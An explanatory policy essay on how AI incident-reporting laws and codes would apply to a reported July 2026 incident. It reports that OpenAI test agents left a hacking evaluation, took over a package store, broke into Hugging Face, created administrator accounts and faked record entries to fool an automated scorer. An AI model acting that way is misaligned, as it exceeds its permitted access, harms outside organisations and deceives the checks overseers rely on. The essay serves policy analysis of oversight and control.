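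The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, separates the risks more clearly. It is a voluntary way for companies to meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI has signed it. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess. Three (weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) mainly concern what a model enables people to do. The fourth is loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition doesn't require deaths or a minimum amount of damage.

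### Whether OpenAI would have had to report the July attack

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights, count only if someone dies or is injured. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The July attack injured nobody and apparently did far less than $1 billion in damage.

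The remaining kind is deception, which counts even if no one is harmed. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The attack arguably qualifies. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. The agents also put false entries in their records and created administrator accounts. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found no effect on the logs its monitors read. The company would probably have concluded that it had nothing to report. The same reasoning would apply in New York from 2027.

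The EU code is more demanding. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to meet that test. OpenAI could object that the AI Act covers models on the European market and that most of the agents ran on a model it never released. That argument is weaker for the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

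The deadlines below assume that OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when its staff found the Hugging Face logins. The table also includes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress.

| Rule | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | 15 days | 4 August |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Probably not | 72 hours | 23 July |
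| EU code | Probably, if it covers the models involved | 5 days | 25 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act, had it been law | Probably not | 15 days | 4 August |

Both state laws also set a 24-hour limit for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but this incident apparently posed no such risk.

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, so a duty to report the attack would not have made it public sooner. A duty to report smaller incidents might have helped more. By 5 July, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken over the company's package store. If that had counted as a serious breach, the EU's five-day deadline would have fallen on 10 July, the day before agents obtained private files from Hugging Face. A regulator might not have acted in time, but OpenAI would have had to tell someone outside the company what had happened.

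The state reports are also of limited use to victims. They go to a government office and are exempt from public-records laws. If a developer's agents attack an organisation, the reporting rules don't require the developer to warn it.

### Helen Toner's blind spot

Helen Toner directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), she argues that policymakers focus too much on the moment when a company releases a model and neglect what companies do with unreleased models. She writes that no current policy would have required OpenAI to tell even a government about the attack.

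This is probably right about California, but the EU code may be an exception. California's SB 53 also covers some internal use. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from using their own models internally, and send the state a summary of any assessment of that internal risk, normally every three months. But the companies write these assessments themselves, and the statute doesn't specify which tests they must run.

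Toner proposes that companies regularly test their best internal models, perhaps every quarter, using the tests now required before a release. Regulators could later work inside AI companies, as they already do at major banks. In July, on-site regulators might have helped more than extra tests. The attack began during a test, and testing dangerous models more often creates more opportunities for an escape unless companies also isolate the tests better. A regulator on site might have questioned the decision to restart the tests after the agents had taken over the package store.

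### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to suspend particular users, including those who pose a risk of breaking the law, so it is aimed at misuse as well as loss of control. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, and could fine it up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

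The bill defines loss of control broadly, as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Nobody has to be hurt, so an agent that bought something when its user had asked only for a price might qualify. However, the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

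This exclusion could leave out the July attack, since it began in a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out. Yet the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), presents the bill as a response to the attack. The mismatch may be due to timing, since the draft on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI made its role public.

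The attack arguably still counts, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". Congress could settle the question by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

Even then, the bill's main requirement would have changed little in July, because OpenAI already had an off switch. A duty to monitor internal tests would have helped more, since it might have alerted the company that it needed to use the switch. The bill would be more useful if companies and governments came to depend on AI, because it tells the Secretary to consider requiring a way to move essential work to a backup system or an earlier model.

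In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a separate Senate bill to require an emergency button (Touchberry, 2026: *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul warned that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026: *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*).

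Congress could also weaken the state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a change on 19 November that would let states keep stricter rules.

### Official guidance on groups of agents

The state laws and the Kill Switch Act have no separate rules for groups of agents. The Australian government's industry department commissioned a report on such groups from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. In that report, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort groups by who governs them:

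- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as when an insurer uses several to process its claims, and it can change or stop any of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on rules. None of them can control the whole group.
- In open environments, agents meet on the public internet, where no central authority governs them.

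With each step, a single organisation controls fewer of the safeguards. A company can switch off its own agents but not a supplier's, so it needs agreements on who will act when something goes wrong. On the open internet, it may not even know whose agents it is dealing with.

The July attack complicates this framework. OpenAI ran every agent, so its test belonged under singular governance. But the agents then reached Hugging Face, which had no control over them and no agreement with OpenAI about how they should behave. A company therefore also has to plan for its agents going where it doesn't intend. The framework is also less relevant to misuse, because Reid and colleagues leave out cases in which people break the agreed rules.

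A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out ten principles for managing agents, four of which are especially relevant to the July attack.

- **Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its task requires. OpenAI's shared login, which let agents save files as well as download them, gave them more.
- **Traceable identity** means that people can tell which agent did something and who is responsible for it. This is difficult when many agents share a login. It also helps against misuse that relies on stolen keys.
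- **Multi-agent stability** concerns whether agents remain safe when they interact. Testing each agent alone can't establish this, as the off-switch games showed.
- **Interruptibility** means that people can stop an agent while it is working. In July OpenAI could do this, but Hugging Face could not.

Some of the principles are more ready for use than others. Least privilege, which means limiting a system to the access it needs, is ordinary security practice, but the companion report describes safety in multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research. A legislature could require least privilege now, but companies would be unsure how to comply with a law that required multi-agent stability.

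The Consensus also states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. The state laws provide an incentive by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety plans. In New York, a company that promised least privilege in its plan and then ignored it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The threshold for a large developer is $500 million in annual revenue, so that penalty would be at most 0.2% of the company's revenue for a year.

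### Present harms and large firms

Some critics think that rules about loss of control address the wrong problem. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, objected that talk of hypothetical risks distracted from harms AI companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. Legislators have limited time, and a law that covers only catastrophes would not help someone whose private records an agent has read.

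But the two kinds of problem often need different remedies. The Singapore Consensus lists child safety and mental health among its priorities, and it describes the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature. The main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards, and research on loss of control does not stop them from doing so. Agents have also broken into real companies, so loss of control in the looser sense is no longer only hypothetical. The objection is strongest against the very high thresholds in the state laws. Requiring reports of smaller incidents would help with present harms and give earlier warning of larger ones.

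Another objection is that such rules protect large firms from competition. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, argued in 2023 that big companies were stoking fears of human extinction to get rules that would burden open-source rivals. The usual reply is that the rules apply only to the largest companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and the Kill Switch Act would cover only companies that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous year. A lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expects few companies to reach that threshold.

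The reply works for most start-ups but is less convincing for companies that let people download their models. A developer can't shut down a copy running on someone else's computer, so a strict shutdown rule would favour companies that keep their models on their own servers. The bill seems to avoid this problem by covering models offered through hosted services and similar channels. But its shutdown power would then be useless against criminals who run downloaded models themselves, as the makers of exploit_agent did.
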